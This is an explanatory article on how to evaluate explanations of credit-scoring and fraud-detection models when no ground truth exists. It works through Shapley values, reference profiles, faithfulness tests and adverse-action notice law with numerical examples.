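# Evaluating explanations of financial models without ground truth: faithfulness, stability and user studies

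## Why explanations of financial models have no correct answer to compare against

Lenders and fraud teams use machine-learning models to score applications, and they often need reasons for an individual score. A US lender that refuses an applicant, for instance, must give the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. When the model is too complex to read, the reasons come from an explainer, a separate program that takes the trained model and one applicant's record and usually returns a list of the inputs that mattered most. A lender can check the model's predictions by waiting to see who defaults, but nobody has the correct explanations (the ground truth) to compare the explainer's lists against, so researchers have had to devise indirect tests.

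### A credit model and a fraud model

A credit-scoring model estimates an applicant's probability of default from their record, such as card balances and limits, missed payments and the age of the credit file. The lender picks a cutoff and declines anyone whose estimated risk is above it. Some of these models are very simple. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) contains one with five inputs. Revolving utilisation, the share of available card credit in use, adds 10 points at 100% and proportionally less below that. Any past delinquency adds 9 points, and eight or more open credit lines add 1. Being 52 or over subtracts 2 points, and having a real-estate loan subtracts 1. A second table converts the total into a risk of serious delinquency, which is 2.8% up to 9 points, 14.0% from 10 to 14, 26.8% from 15 to 17, and eventually 90.0%. A lender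 who tolerates a 10% risk would flag everyone with 10 points or more.

A 40-year-old with 60% utilisation, one past delinquency, nine open credit lines and no mortgage scores 6 + 9 + 1 = 16 points. The risk is 26.8%, and the lender flags the application.

Fraud models have more inputs and a much rarer target. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) released synthetic datasets that imitate a real bank's online account openings. Each application has thirty inputs, including employment status, whether the phone number is valid, and how often applications come from the same postcode. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications are fraudulent, depending on the month, and the bank rejects any customer the model flags. Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the cutoff because, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out, a model that flags nobody is almost 99% accurate when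 about 1% of applications are fraudulent. *FairGBM* (2022) describes the usual alternative, a cutoff that wrongly blocks at most 5% of legitimate customers. Among 100,000 applications with 1,000 frauds, that limit permits 4,950 wrongful rejections, so even a model that caught every fraudster could reject about five legitimate customers for each fraudster.

### Explaining a model after the fact

The scorecard needs no explainer because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A shallow decision tree doesn't need one either, since each prediction follows one path from root to leaf, as Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*.

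Lenders give up this convenience because readable models frequently miss complex relationships and predict less well, according to *A comprehensive review on financial explainable AI* (Yeo, Van Der Heever and colleagues, 2025). A common replacement is a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its advantage, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, is that the effect of utilisation can vary with payment history and file age. The bank can look up every split in every tree, but this will not give a loan officer a reason for a decision. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training, is meant to provide one. Credit scoring researchers mostly study two such procedures, SHAP and LIME, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

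SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes from cooperative game theory a rule for sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs. The payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a reference profile, which may be another applicant or an average. Start from the reference profile, switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each switch. The movements depend on the order of switching, so repeat this for every possible order and average. The average movement for input i is its Shapley value:

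φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n inputs, and S is any group of them without i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others are "absent", which for now means set to the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs there are two orders, each with weight one half. Compare the 16-point borrower with a reference profile that is identical except for 20% utilisation and no delinquency. The reference has 3 points and a risk of 2.8%. Raising utilisation alone to 60% gives 7 points, still 2.8%. Adding the delinquency alone gives 12 points and 14.0%. Both together give 26.8%. So, in percentage points of risk:

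φ(utilisation) = ½(2.8 − 2.8) + ½(26.8 − 14.0) = 6.4

φ(delinquency) = ½(14.0 − 2.8) + ½(26.8 − 2.8) = 17.6

The two sum to 24.0, the whole gap. The thirty inputs of the fraud data form more than a billion groups S, so software generally either approximates the result or exploits the structure of particular models.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The simple model is typically linear with only a few inputs, and its coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the weighted squared gap between g and the real model f, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to applicant x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.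 Someone has to choose how wide a neighbourhood πₓ covers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the real model is strongly non-linear even within that neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have secured it. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the smallest change is not always one that the applicant can make.

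### Where a correct answer might come from

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes what drives the outcome in the world from what drives the model's prediction, both of which people call ground truth. A default record bears on the first, since it shows whether the prediction came true but not why the model made it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, yet its explanations featured words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. An explanation full of theological vocabulary would have fitted the correct labels but misdescribed the model. Financial labels are also incomplete. Jesus and colleagues point out that in fraud detection the bank learns the truth only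 about applicants it accepted, so the rejected applicants, who have the most use for an explanation, have no label.

An experienced loan officer can't supply the correct answer either. The officer might turn down the 16-point borrower because of an insecure job, but the scorecard has no field for employment. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the problem is general, because people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need one. Experts can usefully catch absurd reasons, but their reaction doesn't show whether the explanation method is wrong or is accurately describing an absurd model.

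Even a complete description of the model can leave open which inputs mattered. The scorecard is a good test of this because every part of it is visible. Here are four ways to account for the same 24.0 percentage points of extra risk.

| Rule | Utilisation | Past delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Switch utilisation first | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| Switch delinquency first | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| Average the two orders (Shapley) | 6.4 | 17.6 |
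| Start from the full record and undo one input at a time | 12.8 | 24.0 |

If the borrower missed payments first and ran up the card afterwards, there is a case for switching delinquency first, which makes utilisation the leading reason. Undoing one input at a time shows how much lower the risk would be without that input, but the attributions then add up to 36.8. The methods give different results because the two inputs together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and no fact about the scorecard determines how to divide the excess between them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build synthetic data with a defined true importance for each input, starting from the drop in output when that input is removed, which is the formula behind the last row of the table. A benchmark that used this formula would score the Shapley figures as inaccurate, even though both rows rank delinquency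 first.

The attribution also depends on which output is explained. If the output is scorecard points, there is no dispute because the points add, with 4 for utilisation and 9 for delinquency. If it is the decision at the 10% threshold, the flag is attributed entirely to delinquency, which triggers it in either order, while the higher utilisation never does. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report that explanations of a single model's probability, log odds and accept-or-reject decision disagree in the same way, including over which input is most important and whether its effect is positive or negative.

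An explanation also depends on the reference profile the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the score gap. Revolving credit contributed most when they kept the same applicant and model but used passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar and whose utilisation averaged 27%.

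Shapley values also depend on what it means for an input to be "absent". *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) sets out three versions. Baseline Shapley values replace absent inputs with values from one reference profile. Interventional ones draw the replacements from the data without regard to the applicant's other inputs. Conditional ones draw only on records that match the applicant on the inputs that are present. The conditional version can credit an unused input merely because it correlates with one the model uses. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports an example in which a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet all seven received non-zero attributions. An auditor checking that a lender's model ignores age could easily conclude from such attributions that the model uses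 age when it does not.

Defenders of SHAP cite a theorem by Lundberg and Lee, which shows that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the attributions add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when its contribution to the model rises. Credit researchers still rely on this result. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), for example, justifies its use of SHAP by these theoretical guarantees. But the theorem only fixes how to divide the output for a given v, and the last three paragraphs concern the choice of v. Other conditions are also reasonable, and they can single out a different method. Baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients are each the unique method under their own list of axioms, yet they can give different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function (x₁ + x₂)³, a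 reference of zero, and inputs x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Baseline Shapley values split the total of 216 into 170 and 46. Integrated gradients, which accumulates the function's slope along the straight line from the reference to the input, splits it into 180 and 36.

Some benchmarks try to get around the lack of a correct answer by explaining linear models and treating the coefficients as the truth. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that the coefficients are the same for every applicant, while an explanation of one prediction should depend on the applicant. The scorecard supports their objection, because utilisation has the largest coefficient but does nothing to set a borrower with exactly average utilisation apart from the average.

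Some explanations are still better than others. The division of credit is partly a convention, but anyone with access to the model can check what an explanation implies. Suppose an explainer told the 16-point borrower that the missing mortgage mattered more than the delinquency. Adding a mortgage would lower the total only to 15 and leave the risk at 26.8%, while clearing the delinquency would lower the total to 7 and the risk to 2.8%, so the explanation is wrong under any sensible convention. Such checks are proxies with their own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a paper on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

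### Faithful, plausible, stable, useful

The mortgage check tests faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Stability is how little it changes when the application, the random seed, the data sample or the model changes slightly. Usefulness is whether it helps people do their job better.

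A single loan can show how plausibility, faithfulness, stability and usefulness differ. Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a boosted model that, because of a quirk in the training data, gives worse scores to applications sent at night, and that our borrower applied at two in the morning. The explainer lists the missed payment and the card balance, which the loan officer finds convincing. But changing the hour to noon brings the score under the cutoff, while removing the missed payment doesn't. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful. It may also be perfectly stable, if the explainer prints "missed payment" for everybody. A list headed by "hour of application" would look like a bug, but it would be faithful and very useful to the developer who has to repair the model.

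An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights are irrelevant to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences, as explanations of credit refusals seem to. Yang, Du and Hu (2019) warn in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that developers who pursue user satisfaction too far end up with explanations that persuade people instead of informing them.

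### From computed tests to real users

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how far the score moves when the top-ranked input changes. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay participants, do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an application and its explanation, or say what would have to change for a different result. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their actual work, such as fraud analysts ruling on flagged transactions. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as the strongest evidence, and they want it to include a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by other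 humans help.

User studies are the most expensive way to evaluate explanations, and few papers include them. Rawal and colleagues report that, of roughly 300 papers that proposed new explainers, one in seven included a user study and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

It makes more sense for a bank to start with computed tests of faithfulness and stability than with human studies, although Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed measures chiefly where human studies have already validated the proxy. Computed tests cost little and can eliminate an explainer before any analyst spends an hour on it. Simplified tasks with lay participants come next, and trials with analysts or loan officers come last. If a bank began with its analysts, an explainer like the one with the punctuation marks could score very well, and the analysts' performance would not reveal the flaw.

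## Deciding what an explanation must get right

An evaluator has to decide what an explanation means before testing its faithfulness. Suppose an explainer lists "past delinquency, utilisation". That might mean that the predicted risk would fall without those two inputs, that the two alone are enough to produce a high predicted risk, or only that delinquency matters more than utilisation. Each reading needs a different test, and the same list can pass one test and fail another.

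Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break such tests down into three choices: which altered records to compare with the applicant's real one, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. In symbols:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ∼ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, x is the applicant's record, and s is the model's score. The rule ν draws comparisons ω, ℓ grades the model's response to each comparison, and A combines the grades, usually by averaging them.

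For the 16-point borrower, these choices can change which explanation scores better. Shapley values attributed 6.4 percentage points of risk to utilisation and 17.6 to delinquency, while resetting one input at a time gave 12.8 and 24.0. One possible test resets some inputs to their reference values and compares the sum of their attributions with the actual fall in risk. If it resets one input at a time, the one-at-a-time explanation is exactly right and both Shapley figures are 6.4 points too low. If it resets both inputs together, the risk falls by 24.0 points, so Shapley is exactly right and the one-at-a-time explanation is 12.8 points too high. Over all three comparisons, Shapley has the lower mean squared error (27.3 against 54.6) but the higher median squared error (41.0 against 0). If the test only checks which input matters more, the two explanations tie.

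Shanklin and colleagues prove that three published faithfulness tests can disagree about explanations of the same prediction. They favour the view that this happens because the shared requirement is incomplete. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of inputs doesn't make a definite claim that can be checked for accuracy, so the purpose of the explanation has to determine what the claim is. They prefer this view to two others, that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness or that they agree on what to measure but measure it with different errors. If they are right, evaluators should look for the test that fits the explanation's use rather than a single correct test.

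Shanklin and colleagues seem right about the missing claim. Their other evidence is that eight published tests all fit the formula and share one standard of accuracy. This evidence is weaker because the formula only admits tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered records. That rules out from the start the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation. The formula also excludes tests that delete an input and retrain the model. The argument covers only feature attributions and lists of selected inputs, though Shanklin and colleagues think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals.

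### What US law asks of a refusal notice

The adverse action notice is a good test case because the law settles some of the choices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements, requires lenders to give reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation that covers notices, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored. It may not leave out a principal factor, even one that will baffle the applicant (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). Passing on the key factors behind an applicant's credit score doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the lender's own decision.

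The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. There is no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A notice therefore lists the principal reasons without the amounts that the underlying attributions assign to them.

The commentary prescribes no method for selecting the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. Both examples require a separate score for each factor. A scorecard provides these scores but a boosted model does not, so a lender using a boosted model must first construct them.

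In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the proper use of its sample notice forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons, saying that it wanted to keep guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement.

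In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a policy that harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reports that a court challenge is pending, with briefing due to run into January 2027. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the 2026 rule left in place both the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination, and the CFPB's overview of Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action notices.

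That ban is one reason faithfulness matters here. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, but this only works if a lender can't cite a harmless factor when the real reason was a protected characteristic. Notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their next application.

### How one bank's researchers pick the reasons

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, set out a procedure for choosing the reasons. They worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, which later filed a patent application for it. It runs as follows:

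1. Put inputs that measure much the same thing into one group.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute a Shapley value for each group, switching whole groups between the reference values and the applicant's. The output is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.
4. Name the groups with the largest contributions.

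Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers with ten inputs. Their model was a neural network, constrained so that the predicted risk could never fall when, for example, the number of overdue accounts rose. They sorted the inputs into five groups, which reduced the number of model evaluations per applicant from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 2⁵ = 32. They set the cutoff at a 25% risk of default. They used the 75th percentile of every input as the reference profile, which gave a predicted risk of 1.6%.

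One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, or −0.876 in log-odds. The reference was at −4.117, a gap of 3.241. Credit age accounted for 1.925 of the gap, credit inquiries for 1.173, balances for 0.126 and utilisation for 0.018. Overdue accounts contributed nothing. The notice would name credit age and number of inquiries.

Grouping would change the reasons given to a second applicant, whose risk was 85.8%. Without grouping, the two largest contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (1.850) and the total amount overdue (1.712), so a two-reason notice would have given essentially the same reason twice. With grouping, the notice would list overdue accounts (4.476) and credit age (1.785).

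The three separate overdue figures add up to 4.546, not 4.476. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values, so a lender can't run ordinary SHAP and add up the results. They also note that a large contribution from a revolving-credit group does not show whether the notice should name high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

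Shanklin and colleagues derive the faithfulness test that this procedure implies. The test resets groups of factors in every combination, with weights derived from the Shapley formula. It then measures the correlation between the fall in log-odds and the share of the notice's reasons that were reset. Among notices of a given length, the one that the procedure selects always scores highest, so a bank would learn nothing by using this test to validate the procedure.

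So the bank has to argue that this is the right test for a notice, and Shanklin and colleagues have doubts about that. In their four-factor loan example, the notice omits the two factors whose correction would have helped the applicant most, because of how the Shapley rule splits joint effects.

### Choosing the reference profile

Nair and colleagues do not settle on one reference profile. They say that lenders commonly use an applicant with values at or near the best possible, and suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, either across all inputs or only across those the applicant can readily change.

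Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and the applicant needs to know where they fell short. The first of the CFPB's two example methods also compares the applicant with a reference near the threshold.

Nair and colleagues' own example supports this. The approval cutoff, a 25% risk, is −1.099 in log-odds, and the refused applicant was at −0.876. The applicant therefore missed approval by 0.223, only about 7% of the 3.241 gap between them and an excellent applicant. The other 93% separates a barely acceptable applicant from an excellent one, so the notice mostly explains why the applicant wasn't excellent. The three inquiries of the past year contributed 1.010 before grouping, and their effect is close to linear, so one fewer would probably have been enough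 for approval.

Because the scorecard adds points, it is easy to see how the reasons change with the applicant we compare the borrower to. Our borrower has 16 points, and anyone with 9 or fewer passes. The strongest possible applicant has −3 points, with no card debt, no delinquency, few credit lines, a mortgage and an age of 52 or over. Two other applicants only just pass. One has 80% utilisation and nine credit lines, and the other has only a past delinquency. The table gives the borrower's excess points over each applicant.

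| Reference profile | Delinquency | Utilisation | Credit lines | Age | No mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest applicant (−3 points) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Just passes, high utilisation (9 points) | 9 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just passes, past delinquency (9 points) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two who just pass | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When a refused applicant is compared with the strongest applicant, the third reason for refusal is being under 52. That reason is useless to a 40-year-old, and plenty of people under 52 get the loan. It disappears when the applicant is compared with either of the two references near the threshold instead.

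But they disagree completely about the main reason, so "near the threshold" doesn't fully specify the comparison. Averaging over many applicants who just passed, as in the CFPB's first method, gives a steadier answer than relying on any one of them. Nair and colleagues note two drawbacks of using the nearest approvable point for each applicant: the boundary is itself an estimate from data, and a lender may struggle to explain to its customers why each faced a different comparison.

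The law doesn't require a particular reference, since the CFPB's second method compares the applicant with all applicants. The arithmetic doesn't determine the reference either, because every row of the table adds up exactly to the gap it explains. Sudjianto and Burakov note that an exact allocation does not show that the reference was appropriate. The evaluator has to defend the reference separately and write it down.

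### Borrowers, fraud analysts and validators

A borrower in the European Union can ask for an account of the procedure behind a credit decision as well as a list of reasons. The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought it should also give her the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this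 information.

On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, according to the ruling as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site. The legal news site Mondaq reports that handing over a complex formula or an algorithm would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

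"Actually applied" is a faithfulness requirement, much like "actually considered or scored" in the US. But a short, readable account is hard for a borrower to verify, a problem the expert tried to solve by listing other people's scores.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so lenders should check the current timetable.

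The Act's high-risk category for credit assessment exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud analyst also needs a different kind of explanation, because they have to decide whether a flagged application is really fraudulent. Ordinary legitimate applications of the same type are a better comparison for this than an applicant just under the cutoff, who may also be a fraudster. Since most flagged customers may well be honest, the analyst also needs to see evidence against fraud, which a refusal notice never mentions. The explanation can include signals that the bank would not want to reveal to the applicant.

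A model validator checks whether the bank should be using the model at all, and is less interested in any single applicant. US regulators replaced their guidance on this work on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to assess a model's "conceptual soundness", which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. The guidance is not binding. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The bulletin also rescinds the 2011 guidance and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

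For a validator, the comparisons should cover approved applicants as well as refused ones, and an average can hide the fault the validator is looking for. For example, the boosted model gives worse scores to applications sent at night. If the hour of application usually ranks fifth or sixth among the inputs, it will rarely appear on a notice that lists four reasons. A validator who read only the notices could miss the fault even if every notice gave the principal reasons accurately.

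## Testing faithfulness by changing the inputs

Once an evaluator has decided what an explanation should get right, they can test it by changing an applicant's record and seeing what happens to the model's score. Most published tests follow the same steps:

1. Choose some inputs, usually those with the largest attributions.
2. Replace their values, for example with those of the reference profile.
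3. Run the model on the altered record.
4. Compare the change in score with what the explanation implies.

The tests differ mainly in the last step. Some check whether the attributions predict how far the score moves. Others check only whether the score moves when the inputs the explanation names are changed, or whether those inputs keep the score high when the others are changed. If every input added a fixed amount to the score, all the tests that reset inputs to reference values would rank the same explanation highest, but when inputs interact, they can rank different ones highest.

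### A refused applicant with four adverse factors

Shanklin and colleagues describe a refused applicant with a short credit history, high utilisation, a past delinquency and several recent credit inquiries. Together these put the log-odds of default 9.5 above the reference profile. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and high utilisation together add 4, but either one alone adds nothing.

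| | Short history | High utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Fall in log-odds when reset alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

As with the scorecard, the Shapley values split the joint effect, while resetting one input at a time counts it twice.

In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for applicant x, which in this example is the log-odds above the reference. s(x∖S) is the score after resetting the inputs in the set S to their reference values. s(x|S) is the score after resetting every input except those in S. φᵢ is the attribution of input i.

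### Do the attributions predict the score changes?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change that occurs:

infidelity = E over I of [ ( Iᵀφ − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

I is a random change to the record, and Iᵀφ is the sum of each input's change multiplied by its attribution. Lower infidelity is better. The multiplication is appropriate only if an attribution is an amount per unit of input, but a Shapley value is already a total. An evaluator can avoid this problem by coding each factor as 1 at the applicant's value and 0 at the reference value. Iᵀφ is then the sum of the attributions of the inputs that were reset to their reference values.

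Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the same two quantities but check only that they rise and fall together:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S with |S| = m of ( Σ over i ∈ S of φᵢ , s(x) − s(x∖S) )

The test resets m inputs at a time. A result of 1 is the best possible and −1 the worst.

With m = 1, the falls corresponding to Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The history and the utilisation have the smallest Shapley values but cause the largest falls, so the correlation is −0.75. This makes the explanation look nearly backwards, even though the Shapley values are exact.

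With m = 2 there are six pairs:

| Pair reset | Sum of Shapley values | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| History, utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| History, delinquency | 5 | 7 |
| History, inquiries | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 5 | 7 |
| Utilisation, inquiries | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The correlation is now +0.45, with the same applicant, model and explanation as before. The next table adds m = 3 and compares the Shapley values with the one-at-a-time figures of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5.

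| Inputs reset together | Correlation, Shapley | Correlation, one-at-a-time | Infidelity, Shapley | Infidelity, one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.34 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.92 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

As with the scorecard's two inputs, the one-at-a-time figures score better when inputs are reset singly, and Shapley values score better when more inputs are reset together. For pairs, the two explanations tie on infidelity, but Shapley values do better on the correlation.

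Yeh and colleagues prove that this kind of bias is general. If the test resets one input at a time, the one-at-a-time figures have the lowest possible infidelity. If it makes tiny changes to one input at a time, the gradient, which is the slope of the score in each input, has the lowest. If it resets groups of every size, weighted as in the Shapley formula, Shapley values have the lowest. That formula gives infinite weight to resetting every input at once, which forces the attributions to add up to the whole gap. The evaluator's choice of how to change the inputs therefore largely determines which method scores best.

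The correlation also doesn't detect some large errors. It stays the same if an explainer doubles every attribution or adds 10 to each. Doubling the Shapley values, however, raises the infidelity for single resets from 2.0 to 3.8. Infidelity is the better choice if the reader will see the amounts, as a model validator might. A refusal notice doesn't show amounts, so it makes more sense to test which inputs it lists.

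### Does changing the named inputs move the score?

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, delete the words that an explanation picks out and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They call the fall comprehensiveness. For a set R of named inputs:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

If the prediction falls sharply when the evaluator changes the inputs named in the explanation, it depended on those inputs. The evaluator cannot delete credit utilisation from a loan application, so they reset it to a reference value.

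Suppose an explanation is limited to two factors. The delinquency and the inquiries have the two largest Shapley values, and resetting both lowers the log-odds by 5.5. Resetting the utilisation and the delinquency lowers the log-odds by 7, so that pair scores higher on comprehensiveness.

The comparison is fair only between lists of equal length. A list of all four factors would score 9.5, the maximum here, without telling anyone which of them mattered. *RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, gets around the choice of length with a deletion curve. It removes the pixels in order of importance, from most to least, and plots the score as they disappear. A good ordering makes the score drop early and leaves a small area under the curve. For n inputs, with Sₖ standing for the k highest-ranked:

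deletion area = Σ over k from 0 to n of s(x∖Sₖ)

Some implementations join the points with straight lines or rescale the axis, but neither changes which order has the smallest area. Utilisation and history tie in the Shapley order. With utilisation placed first, the applicant's score goes 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0, 0, for an area of 20. The best possible order (utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history) gives 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0, for an area of 17.5. A random order averages 20.4, so the exact Shapley values do only slightly better than chance on this test.

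*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves that sorting inputs by Shapley value need not give the best curve, even with only three inputs. Shapley order is always best for logistic regression and any other model whose score is an increasing function of a sum of separate effects. A lender that used deletion curves to validate SHAP on a logistic scorecard would therefore learn little about how SHAP performs on a boosted model.

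The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, makes much smaller changes. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark that includes several credit datasets, add a little random noise to the top-k features and hold the rest fixed:

PGI = E over x′ of | s(x) − s(x′) |

x′ is the noisy copy of the record, and a higher PGI is better. Agarwal and colleagues compute it for every k and report the area under the resulting curve. PGI depends only on the order in which the attributions rank the inputs, as *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) points out. The same is true of deletion curves, so none of these tests can detect an explainer that gets the order right and the amounts wrong.

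### Are the named inputs enough on their own?

DeYoung and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, keeps the named inputs and removes everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x|R)

This time a small fall is good, because it means that the named inputs can sustain the score by themselves. (The name is confusing, since lower sufficiency is better. Dasgupta and colleagues also use the word for something different, namely how often other records to which the same explanation applies get the same prediction.)

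| Named pair | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| History, utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

The sufficiency test reverses the earlier result. With only the delinquency and the inquiries left, the score is 5.5, a fall of 4. With only the utilisation and the delinquency left, it is 3, a fall of 6.5, because high utilisation raises the score only when combined with the short history.

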